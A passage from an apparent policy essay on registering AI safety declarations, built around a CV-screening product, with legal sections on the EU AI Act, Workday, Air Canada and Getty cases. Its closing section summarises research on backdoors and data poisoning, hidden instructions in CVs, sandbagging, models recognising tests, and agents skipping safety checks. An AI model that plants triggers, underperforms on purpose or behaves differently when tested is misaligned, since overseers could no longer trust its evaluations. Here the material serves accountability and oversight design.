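| Redesigns the results page without changing its content | No | Not substantial |
| Moves to Model M's successor under a test procedure it had described | Yes | Probably not substantial if the product passes |
| Makes the same move in a hurry because the developer has retired Model M | No | Substantial if accuracy or robustness no longer meets the requirements |
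| Fine-tunes on one employer's past hiring decisions | No | Probably substantial, because results for different groups may change |
| Starts selling the product for choosing whom to promote | No | Substantial, because the purpose is new |

The vendor is the first to judge whether a change is substantial, and it has an interest in finding that it is not. If the vendor writes into the first assessment that it will replace the model every few months, and sets the tests each replacement must pass, most replacements will not count as substantial changes. This is a sensible incentive to plan changes in advance, provided that the tests are demanding.

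The Act defines intended purpose partly by what the provider writes in its sales material. Suppose a provider registered a tool that ranks CVs for recruiters to review, and now promises in a new brochure that the tool will "reject unsuitable applicants automatically". The provider may have changed the intended purpose even if the code is the same.

The legal test is too loose for a register of measured claims. If hidden instructions start to succeed 0.6% of the time instead of 0.2%, the declaration becomes false, but the vendor could plausibly argue that its product still complies because the Act sets no maximum rate. The test also applies to AI systems, so when the developer updates a general-purpose model, the vendor has to notice and ask whether its own product has changed substantially. A register needs a simpler rule under which an entry stops covering a system once a listed hash changes,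 until the system's maker has tested the new version.

### Recording what a model was built from

A hash identifies a model but doesn't show where it came from. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to record a model's origins. A model map is a diagram in which each point is a website, dataset, benchmark, model or online AI service, and each arrow shows how one influenced another. The 13 types of arrow include one model generating training data for another, filtering its data, and grading its answers. Each arrow can also carry a date and the passage of text that supports the connection.

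The researchers built maps by hand for 15 model families, using technical reports published between 2023 and 2025. They found 2,778 connections among 1,161 items, some of which were nine steps away from the finished model. A second person rechecked 285 of the connections and agreed almost perfectly on their types. To keep the work manageable, the researchers stopped following a path when it reached a website, an online AI service, an unknown item or another large model. Because the maps stop at other large models, a vendor can link to the developer's map instead of redrawing it.

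The maps revealed things the developers had apparently missed. The developers of OLMo 3, an unusually open model, avoided using Meta's Llama models directly because of the licence. But one of their datasets drew on another in which Llama had rewritten some of the questions. They had also trained OLMo 3 on questions from one of the benchmarks used to evaluate it. A developer might make the same mistake with the outside firm's 20,000 hidden instructions, and a map would be one way to catch it. Some models also inherit traits from their training data.

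A map contains only what developers disclose. OLMo 3's has 681 items and GPT-4's has 38, more because OpenAI is secretive than because GPT-4 is simpler. Hong and colleagues want regulators to require disclosure of these connections, and note that California's training-data law covers whether a developer used synthetic data but not which model produced it. For safety declarations, the short chain from model to product matters most, because the registrar needs it to trace a fault in Model M to the products that use it. Each published map works backwards from one model, so the registrar would have to combine many of them.

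### Expiry, re-testing and withdrawal

A declaration can become false even if the system doesn't change, because attackers find new tricks. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that a new attack or an unnoticed update makes the entry for Model M wrong. The chance that it is wrong would be about 11% after six months and 38% after two years, the interval at which New York developers must renew their statements. It seems reasonable for claims about resistance to hidden instructions to expire after six months. A vendor's selection rates could expire after a year, unless the applicants or the jobs change sooner.

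Some events should trigger a test before the expiry date, such as a new hash, a published attack that works on similar models, or a credible complaint. A full retest each time would be wasteful, so the developer could start with 300 doctored CVs from the secret pool. If the attack success rate had risen to 1%, at least one of these would succeed about 95% of the time. But there is a 45% chance of at least one success even at the declared rate of 0.2%, so a single success should lead to the full test of 1,500 CVs, not to withdrawal.

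Suppose the developer updates Model M on 12 January 2027. Its servers return the new hash with every score, and the vendor's software detects that it doesn't match the entry. The register marks the entry "not tested for the current version". A quick test finds one success in 300, and the full test then finds nine in 1,500. Seven would be good reason to challenge the entry, so the registrar suspends the claim on 29 January. The developer can restore the old version or file a new claim, but it could not honestly promise 0.2% for the new version on this evidence, because nine successes in 1,500 put the 95% upper bound just over 1%.

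The registrar should keep the old text and show both when the entry was suspended and when the fault probably began. An employer that knew just the suspension date might review only the CVs it ranked after 29 January, even though the unreliable scores began on the 12th. The employer would also need its own log of which version scored each CV, so that it or an applicant could later work out which entry applied to a rejection.

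Correcting an entry should have different consequences from withdrawing a product. Under the AI Act, *withdrawal* stops further supply of a system, while *recall* gets it back from deployers or disables it. An employer that already has the CV product can keep using it after a withdrawal. If the register showed only "withdrawn", the employer might not realise that the vendor had stopped selling it because it discriminates.

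Unlawful discrimination by a CV screener could also count as a serious incident under the Act, even if nobody is physically hurt, because the definition includes breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. The registrar could mark the vendor's selection-rate claim "under review" when an authority opens an investigation or an independent count contradicts the claim. An unsupported complaint shouldn't be enough, because competitors could then damage one another's entries just by complaining.

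People who relied on the old entry are the hardest to notify, because the registrar doesn't know who read it. The registrar knows which products list Model M as a component, so it can automatically alert their vendors and mark those products' entries too. Vendors know their customers and can pass the warning on, and the licence should require them to do so within a few days. Insurers and others without a contract would have to subscribe to updates for an entry. Only the employer can reach the rejected applicants, since their names shouldn't be in a public register. The registrar's notice should therefore list the affected dates and versions, so that employers can find those applicants and look at their CVs again.

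## Legal duties and claims that bind users whatever the register says

A registrar can stop employers from relying on a false statement by suspending it quickly, but some legal duties and claims do not depend on the register entry. For example, an applicant whom the CV product rejected because of their age can sue even if every figure in the register is correct.

Three kinds of legally binding fact that the register doesn't declare matter most to the employer and the vendor. The law places duties on anyone who uses an AI system to make decisions about people. It can also treat a user as the system's provider if the user rebrands, changes or repurposes it. And outsiders may have claims on the model, for example because the developer copied their pictures to train it.

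### Duties on the employer's own use

From 2 December 2027, Article 26 of the AI Act will bind the employer as a deployer of a high-risk system. The text in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy includes these duties:

| Duty | In the CV example |
|---|---|
| Follow the instructions for use | Don't reject the bottom half automatically if the instructions describe a ranking for recruiters to review |
| Give human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support for it | A recruiter has the time and the power to overrule the ranking |
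| Use relevant and sufficiently representative input data, as far as the deployer controls it | Don't feed in CVs that the product can't read properly |
| Monitor the system, and suspend it and report if it may pose a risk | Count who passes, and stop if the gap between groups looks wrong |
| Keep logs for at least six months | Record which version scored each CV |
| Tell people that a high-risk system helps make decisions about them | Put a notice on the application form |
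| Tell staff and their representatives before using the system at the workplace | Warn employees before ranking them for an internal vacancy |

A breach of these duties falls under the Act's higher ceiling for fines. The employer is best placed to discover a breach, since it knows whom it trained and what it told applicants. A register could display the instructions for use but not whether anyone follows them, so a clean entry for the product should be no defence to a breach.

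Employers must keep logs for at least six months, but a rejected applicant may sue later than that. An employer that deletes its logs as soon as the six months end could lose the evidence it needs to defend itself.

Public employers have one duty that does depend on the register. If a city council finds that the high-risk system it plans to use isn't in the EU database, it must not use the system and must tell the provider or distributor.

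### Discrimination claims

Article 26 leaves the employer's other legal duties in place, and the most important of these for hiring is the duty not to discriminate. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California restated the rule that employers can't escape liability by delegating their hiring to someone else. In a disparate-impact claim, the employer may be able to defend the practice by showing that the job requires it, but not by showing that it honestly believed the vendor's declared selection rates.

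*Mobley* concerns whether the vendor is also liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. He says one rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. US anti-discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent. The court held that Workday could be such an agent if, as Mobley alleges, its customers let its software reject applicants or move them forward. It saw no reason to treat software differently from a human recruiter who does the same work.

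The judge tested Workday's argument with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers using it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that applicants could sue the employers for intentional discrimination only if the employers knew. Without liability for agents, it seemed, nobody would be liable. An employer's good faith therefore protects it against claims of intentional discrimination, but under the court's reading of "agent" the vendor can still be liable.

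So far the court has decided only which claims can go ahead, not whether Workday's tools discriminate, but its rulings have increased the vendor's legal exposure. Judge Rita Lin held in March that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute, although two federal appeals courts had taken the opposite view (HR Dive, 2026). In June she let applicants from other states sue under California law because they allege that Workday runs its screening from its California headquarters, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris. Workday's lawyers had objected that applying California law to a Texas employer and a Texas applicant makes no sense, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*.

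More than 15,000 people have now joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's reply of 10 November, in which the company calls itself a software vendor that made none of the hiring decisions. Over 11,500 organisations use its software, and each decides whether to turn on the three features in dispute. Workday also notes that the applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on one of the features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. That comparison is weak evidence about the software, since people who got the job seldom join such a lawsuit. It does show how hard it is for applicants to tell whether AI ranked their CVs. The court will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027.

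Sometimes nobody has the data to detect discrimination. According to Workday, the applicants' expert didn't analyse age because the data they obtained for the lawsuit doesn't include it. Workday told HR Dive that its tools aren't trained to use or identify race, age or disability. But a CV can reveal these things indirectly. Mobley's lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, so software could infer his approximate age, his sex and probably his race without a field for any of them. A vendor that wanted to declare its selection rates by age would first have to collect applicants' ages.

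A register could display those rates, but it couldn't show in advance how the product would affect one employer's applicants. Legislators in some US states are also not inclined to let a clean record defeat a claim. In April 2025, President Trump directed two federal agencies to stop using the disparate-impact theory in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. But private lawsuits continue, and states have strengthened their own laws. Kully (2026), in *Illinois Prohibits Disparate Impact Discrimination*, reports that the Illinois governor signed a law on 31 July that writes the theory into the state's Human Rights Act. The law covers employment, according to the Illinois Department of Human Rights (2026).

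Since 1 October 2026, an employer in Connecticut can't defend itself against a discrimination complaint by pointing to its use of an automated tool (Schwartz, 2026, *Connecticut’s AI Responsibility and Transparency Act*). A court may still consider any testing for bias, including its quality, recency, scope and results, and what the employer did about them. It may also consider a lack of testing, according to the wording quoted in Mondaq's *Connecticut Passes Legislation Regulating the Use of AI in Employment Decisions*.

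A sensible role for a register entry is to help the employer without cancelling the applicant's claim. In a good entry, the date field shows whether a test is recent, and the test population shows its scope. An employer that read an entry with a poor result and did nothing would be worse off for having read it.

### What a chatbot tells people

The employer might also run a chatbot that answers applicants' questions. The best-known ruling on such answers is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a web page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused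 to refund the difference.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

Moffatt won for negligent misrepresentation. For this claim, a person must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and lost out as a result. The tribunal cited *Queen v. Cognos*, a 1993 Canadian case about what a company had told a job applicant at an interview. An employer could therefore face the same claim if its chatbot described a six-month job as permanent and an applicant gave up another job to take it.

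Small-claims decisions like this one don't bind other courts, and Air Canada might have done better if it had produced its contract terms. But British regulators take a similar position on consumer protection. According to the Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for an AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. If the agent breaks consumer law, the business can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

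Air Canada could have discovered the error by comparing the chatbot's answers with its own web page, but the model's developer couldn't have, because its tests wouldn't cover one airline's refund rules. A register entry for Model M wouldn't cover such rules either. But since the claim depends on carelessness, an employer that chose a well-tested model and checked the answers against its own policies would have a better defence than one that did neither.

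*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that published incidents have put organisations on notice that AI agents can exceed their instructions. On this view, an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk, so a company can't use it to deny that the harm was foreseeable. The paper also lists remaining common-law liability among the limits of its proposed registry.

### Becoming a provider by accident

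The employer can become a provider under Article 25 of the AI Act by putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, making a substantial modification to one, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

Repurposing is the easiest to do by accident. Suppose the employer cancels its licence for the CV product, and a recruiter pastes applications into a general-purpose chatbot that costs a few euros a month and asks it to rank them. If the chatbot's developer never intended it for recruitment, the employer has probably created a high-risk system and become its provider. The employer would then have to assess the system's conformity, write technical documentation, sign a declaration of conformity and file an entry in the EU database.

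The original provider must normally give a new one documentation, information about the system's known limitations and how it fails, and technical access for testing. It has no such duty if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A developer can therefore add one sentence to its terms of use and leave the employer to document a model that the employer can't inspect.

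Modifying a system causes a different problem, because the vendor then stops being the provider of the modified version. If the employer has the CV product fine-tuned on its own hiring decisions and results for some groups change, the vendor's entry may still be accurate for every other customer. The employer would not be able to tell from the entry that the vendor was no longer the provider of the employer's version.

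The employer is best placed to discover all this, though its managers may not know what their staff are doing. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests that AI agents are already in use without approval in most organisations. A register could help by prominently displaying each system's intended purpose and any ban on high-risk use. But it would be odd if a vendor's clean entry excused an employer from duties that the employer created by changing the system.

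Contracts can reduce the risk. Under the Act, the rule on names and trademarks does not override contracts that allocate the obligations differently, so an employer that wants its logo on the product should agree in writing that the vendor keeps those obligations. Article 25 also requires the vendor to agree in writing with Model M's developer on what information, technical access and other help the developer will provide.

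### Copyright claims on the model

Everything so far depends on what the user does, but a user can also inherit a problem from how the developer trained the model. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London over its image-generating model, Stable Diffusion. According to Tobitt (2025), Getty dropped a key part of its case during the trial after admitting it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. That left the question of whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs.

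In November 2025, the High Court decided that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's works. According to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims*, the judge accepted that the legal term "article" could cover something intangible, such as a model. But a model had to contain a reproduction of the works to be an infringing copy, and Stable Diffusion didn't store or reproduce them.

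Harbottle & Lewis' *Model Behaviour* points out that importing an infringing model into the UK would have broken the law wherever the training took place. A CV-screening vendor that downloaded an open model to a server in London could be an importer. An employer that only receives the vendor's scores over the internet probably wouldn't be.

The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, saying the legal point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software. Courts in other countries don't have to follow the English decision, which depended on how Stable Diffusion works. If a language model can reproduce a song's lyrics word for word, it's harder to argue that the model contains no copy of them. The vendor could therefore infringe copyright in one country but not in another, even with the same model and the same clean register entry.

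UK law gives some protection to people who act in good faith. According to the passage of the Act that Mondaq quotes, importers infringe only if they knew or "had reason to believe" that the article was an infringing copy. A register could weaken that protection if, for example, it displayed a photographer's complaint against Model M, because the photographer could then argue that every vendor had reason to believe the model infringed. A disputed complaint proves little on its own, so the entry would need to show whether a court had ruled on it.

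The developer is the only party likely to know what it copied. The vendor could read the public summary of the training content and test whether the model recites well-known texts, but neither check would rule out a claim. The register could show lawsuits, rulings and licences with publishers, but not claims not yet made.

### Personal data, licences and deletion orders

A developer may also have trained a model on personal data it had no right to use. EU data protection law gives people rights over information about them, and authorities can order a company to stop processing it or to erase it. A vendor that hosts a copy of Model M may itself be processing a named person's data if a prompt can make the model produce that person's medical history. Responsibility for the breach is more likely to stay with the developer if nobody can extract anything about an identifiable person.

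The vendor and the employer can't inspect the training data, but they can ask about its sources and keep the answers. The AI Act also calls for deployers to use the provider's information in any impact assessment that data protection law requires. A register could display the developer's statement about whether its data is lawful. It would be unfair for that statement to defeat a claim by someone whose data is in the training set and who may never have heard of Model M.

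Licence terms are easier to deal with. A vendor that breaks the licence conditions of an open model may lose its right to use the model and face a claim for damages. A developer that writes both the licence and the register entry can easily include the licence's restrictions in the entry, so the law could reasonably stop it from enforcing any it left out.

The problem is harder when the restriction comes from further back in a model's development, as it might have with OLMo 3, which had a dataset containing questions rewritten by Llama. If Meta's terms had reached that far, a vendor using OLMo 3 could have read the model's licence carefully and still missed them. Meta might not have known that anyone had used Llama in this way.

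An order to delete a model could do more immediate damage. If a court or regulator ordered Model M's developer to delete it because of unlawfully obtained data, the vendor's product would stop working even though the vendor had done nothing wrong. Neither the vendor nor the employer could have known of the order in advance, but it would have a date and a text, so the registrar could enter it within days and alert the affected vendors.

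A clean register entry couldn't sensibly cancel a deletion order, since the developer could then keep profiting from the data. Unless the model put people in immediate danger, an authority could instead delay the deletion for existing users, perhaps by 90 days, to give the vendor time to test a replacement. It could still immediately bar the developer from taking on new customers.

### Whether good faith should protect the user

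The first argument for protecting users who rely on a clean entry is cost. If 1,000 employers each spent €3,000 investigating Model M's training data, they would spend €3 million on the same question, and most would learn little because only the developer has the answer. Land registration avoids this waste by letting a buyer rely on the register, with some exceptions. Careful users would have much less reason to consult an AI register if every old claim still bound them.

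There is also a fairness argument that the photographer should pursue the developer, because the developer copied the photographs and earned money from the model. On this view, an employer that paid for a CV product, read its register entry and saw no complaint has done what anyone could reasonably expect.

People with claims can object that they never agreed to the register. A songwriter would have to monitor thousands of entries, and a job applicant wouldn't know which model to look for. A dishonest developer could also file a false entry for a model that is open to claims, then sell it to customers whose good faith would defeat every claim. Without the compensation that land registries offer, an AI register would transfer the loss to the injured person.

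Land disputes also differ from most of these claims, because two innocent people may want the same house and only one can have it. When the CV product discriminates, the applicant can get compensation from the employer, and the employer can try to recover the money from the vendor. The employer needs protection mainly when the vendor can't pay. Even then, the employer should bear the loss, because it chose the vendor, could have asked about its insurance and benefited from faster screening, while the applicant had no say in any of it.

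Copyright is harder to decide. The owner's main loss comes from the developer's copying, and one employer's use of the model adds little. A fair compromise would excuse users who relied on a clean entry from paying for past use and give them time to change models, while the owner kept the full claim against the developer. To answer the songwriter's objection, this protection should apply only if the developer had published enough about its training data for owners to check for their work. The owner would still lose out if the developer were bankrupt.

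Legislators would also have to respect the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, which forbids countries from making foreign authors' rights depend on formalities such as registration. A rule that cancelled every unregistered copyright claim would probably breach it. Limiting what an innocent user has to pay would be easier to defend.

### A closed list

Users can plan for exceptions they know about. Legislators should therefore publish a closed list of the facts that bind users even when the register shows no problem, much as English land law lists the overriding interests that bind a buyer.

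A fact should get onto the list only if the person who benefits from it couldn't reasonably have registered it first, and the user is better able than that person to prevent or absorb the loss. An applicant's discrimination claim meets both conditions, because applicants can't register a claim before they have applied, and the employer, as the user, can count whom it selects and buy insurance. A developer's own licence restriction fails because the developer could have registered it. Legislators must also be able to describe the fact precisely enough for a user to know what to look for, which rules out a category such as "any other unfair use".

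| Fact that binds despite a clean entry | What the user can do about it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on the user's own use of AI, such as those in Article 26 | Follow the instructions and keep records | None |
| Claims by people whom the user's decisions harm, including discrimination claims | Count outcomes, ask for the vendor's tests, insure | The user keeps any claim against the vendor or developer |
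| Liability for what the user's own AI system tells people | Compare its answers with current policies | Reasonable care is a defence where the claim depends on carelessness |
| Provider status that the user acquires by rebranding, modifying or repurposing | Log changes and new uses | None, though contracts can share out the work |
| Rights of people whose personal data the model contains | Ask about data sources before buying | Time to replace the model, unless people are in immediate danger |
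| Court or regulatory orders against the model | Subscribe to the registrar's alerts | For the first seven days, no penalty for users who didn't know |

The list deliberately omits copyright claims and licence restrictions. Owners could still enforce them against the developer, and against users who knew about them or could have read about them in the register. A user who relied in good faith on an entry that mentioned no such claims or restrictions would owe nothing for past use.

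The list could miss something important, such as a kind of harm nobody has foreseen. A court might want to add such a harm, but then users could never be sure the list was complete. It would be better for legislators to review the list every two years and for additions to bind users only from the date of publication. In the meantime, an injured person could still sue the developer. Claims for death or physical injury shouldn't have to wait for a review, and the second row already covers them when the user's decision caused the harm.

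## Technical facts a correct-looking entry can miss

Employers can plan for the legal facts on a closed list because legislators know what they are, but some technical facts are harder to plan for because even the developer may not know them. The developer of Model M could run its 1,500 tests honestly, report every number correctly and still give the employer the wrong idea of how the CV product will behave. The nine fields in its entry describe only what the developer tested, so the entry needs a tenth field for what those tests could have missed.

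### Planted behaviour

A *backdoor* is behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells customers a service that changes a few details of their applications so that the model always approves them. Someone who planted a backdoor in the CV product could similarly sell applicants small edits that trigger it.

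"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that, for any training procedure, a dishonest trainer can produce a model with a backdoor that no efficient test can detect from inputs and outputs alone. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. Without the trainer's secret key, it is infeasible to find even one input on which the backdoored model and the honest one differ. The developer of Model M could therefore test 1.5 million CVs instead of 1,500 and still miss the backdoor. Someone with access to the weights might still notice that the model contains something unusual.

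A second theorem shows that even an inspector with all the weights and the training data can't tell a backdoored model from a clean one, but only for much simpler models. It covers networks with one hidden layer of random weights and assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of guarantee to pretrained image classifiers. Neither paper proves it for large language models like Model M.

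The theorems describe what a dishonest trainer could do, but they aren't evidence that any model on sale has such a backdoor. An honest developer has more reason to worry about its training data, since language models learn largely from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the data, designed to make the models write gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the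 data, which would have made the largest models the hardest to poison.

Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment on a different behaviour, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. But Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that planted behaviour could survive later training on clean data in models of up to 4 billion parameters, and that ordinary capability tests did not reveal it.

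Backdoors that come from poisoned data should be easier to investigate than the 2022 theorems suggest. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that they can't have the same cryptographic protection if the trigger rule enters training only through the labels on the data. If the model could learn the rule from examples, an investigator can learn it too, given the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, though getting those examples is the hard part. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that reconstructs likely triggers from a model's files without being given them in advance.

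The scanner found 36 of 41 models poisoned to give a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). On those figures, a clean scan cuts the odds that a model has this kind of backdoor by a factor of about eight. The scanner is weaker when a trigger produces varied responses. It also needs the model's weights, which the vendor and the employer don't have.

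A developer knows about any backdoor it planted. An honest developer probably couldn't rule out poisoning by outsiders, but it could scan the weights, record where its data came from and limit who can change the model. The tenth field might then read: "We scanned this version on 12 November 2026 and found no backdoor. The scanner missed 5 of 41 known cases in published tests. Our CV tests cannot rule out a planted trigger."

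### Traits passed on through generated data

To protect applicants' privacy, the vendor might avoid real applications and train its product on 10,000 sample CVs that another model has written and ranked. The product may then pick up some of that model's preferences, even if a member of staff reads the samples and finds nothing objectionable.

A model can pick up a preference from fine-tuning data that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues first reported this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers told one model, the teacher, to love cats and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes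 chose cats.

Nief and colleagues then showed that the effect is fragile. In one of their tests, a small Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a bias toward wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% with no standing instructions. The effect also depended on LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found the effect only in this kind of low-rank training, and mainly when teacher and student started from the same model.

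This is less reassuring for the vendor than it looks. A small company would probably choose LoRA to save money, and it would sensibly keep the same standing instructions in the finished product as in training. The trait came through most strongly under those conditions. If the vendor also fine-tuned Model M on CVs that Model M had written, teacher and student would have the same origin.

Reading the generated CVs more carefully wouldn't solve the problem. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model with a preference for dolphins paraphrased ordinary text, and student models trained on the paraphrases became about 19 percentage points more likely to prefer dolphins. The rise was still 18 points when the text contradicted the preference. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that harmless-looking generated text increased social bias in three model families. One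 of them was Llama 3.1, in which Nief and colleagues had found no subliminal learning.

The vendor knows which model wrote its training CVs, so it can test that model directly, for example by checking whether it ranks men and women alike, and then repeat the test on the finished product. A developer that buys a dataset, or collects web pages that other people's models wrote, often can't trace the source, which is one reason to keep a model map. Tests find only the traits someone thinks to look for, so a vendor that checks sex and age could miss a preference for graduates of one university. Its entry should therefore name the model that wrote the training data, list the traits the vendor measured in both models, and say that it didn't test for others.

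### Behaviour and abilities that tests don't bring out

A test measures what a model did with the instructions, tools and computing power the testers gave it. *Frontier Lag* argues that a claim about a model's abilities that omits these conditions applies only to one testing configuration. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting ability as a function of computing power, because a single score at a fixed amount can hide what the model does with more. A declaration should therefore say that a model did not do something with a stated amount of computing power, rather than that it can't do it.

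A model might also perform below its ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether people could detect this. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on some tests. A second team, given 160 person-hours to find them, classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one underperformer and flagging all three normal models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

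Training did recover the hidden ability, and a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore both underperforming models to full performance. Training sometimes improved normal models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. That ambiguity matters less for a register than it did in the exercise, because users need to know what a model can do, not whether it was underperforming on purpose. A laboratory could train the model briefly on the task, test it again and report the higher figure. Taylor and colleagues warn that their underperformers, which all came from one base model, may have been easier to restore than a model that underperforms for reasons of its own.

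Models can also behave differently because they recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a set of 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, roughly the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest. Li and colleagues report that Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 among nine models in 2025, though with different transcripts and questions.

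Those figures show that models can recognise a test when asked whether they are in one, but not that they act on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises research that found little change in behaviour when reasoning models remarked that they were being tested. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on it are separate abilities. Anthropic reported only modest effects on behaviour in Claude Sonnet 5, although that model mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models did.

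Readers have nonetheless already missed some results because models recognised that they were being tested. Anthropic left out the full results of one set of tests that put Claude Haiku 4.5 in extreme situations, such as an opportunity for blackmail. It explained that the model had remarked so often that it was in a test that the company didn't trust the results to represent the model's real behaviour (quoted in Willison, 2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment for a similar reason.

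This is probably less of a problem for the CV product than for a chatbot, because a request to score a CV looks much the same in a test as in real hiring. But the developer's 1,500 test CVs all came from one outside firm. If they shared a style or the same invented employers, a model could in principle tell them apart from real ones. The developer could check by adding the hidden instructions to real CVs, with the applicants' consent, and comparing the failure rates.

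The developer is also best placed to measure how often a model recognises tests, because it can examine the model's internal activity. Reading the model's written reasoning isn't enough, since Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did not always write that it recognised a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier trained on internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models examined. In the tenth field, the developer could report how often the model recognised its tests, how it measured this, and whether the failure rate changed when the tests looked more realistic. If the developer didn't check, it should say so there.

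### Why a model's property is not its product's property

*Boiling the Frog* (2026) treats safety as a property of a model working through a particular *harness*, the software that controls it, in a particular environment. Model M's declared failure rate of 0.2% applies when it scores English CVs without web access or other tools. The vendor then adds PDF text extraction, web search, memory and a second model that checks the first.

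Some additions make the product safer than the model. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) tested defences for CV screeners on synthetic CVs and counted an attack as successful only if it changed the screening outcome. Keeping hidden text separate from the rest of the CV stopped every attack in the test, but 16.7% of attacks still succeeded against filters without that separation. Barach designed both the defence and the test, so an independent test might find attacks that get through. Still, a vendor that builds carefully on a mediocre model could have a lower failure rate than one that uses Model M carelessly, and the employer couldn't tell this from the developer's entry.

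The web search could make the vendor's other declaration false. Suppose Model M passes 20% of men and 20% of women, and the vendor has declared that the gap is no more than two percentage points. The product then searches the web to confirm each successful applicant's last job and drops anyone whose job it can't confirm. If it can't confirm the jobs of 5% of these men and 20% of these women, perhaps because more women have changed their surname, it passes 19% of men and 16% of women, a gap of three points. The developer's measurements would still be correct. The search would also bring in web page text, which the hidden-instruction tests didn't cover.

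Memory can change how a product behaves even if nobody tampers with it. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), AI agents did routine clean-up work and kept notes, then were given tasks where a mistake would do more harm. Without notes, the agents took unsafe actions less than 1% of the time. With notes, the rate was between 66% and 81% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and between 35% and 58% for Claude Opus 4.7. A note written after a user asked the agent to stop requesting confirmation also led it to skip safety checks it could have run by itself. The researchers chose these scenarios for their risk, so the rates in everyday use would be lower. But a recruiter might tell the CV product to stop asking before it sends rejections for a small vacancy. Months later, a wrongly set filter could lead it to reject 400 people without asking anyone.

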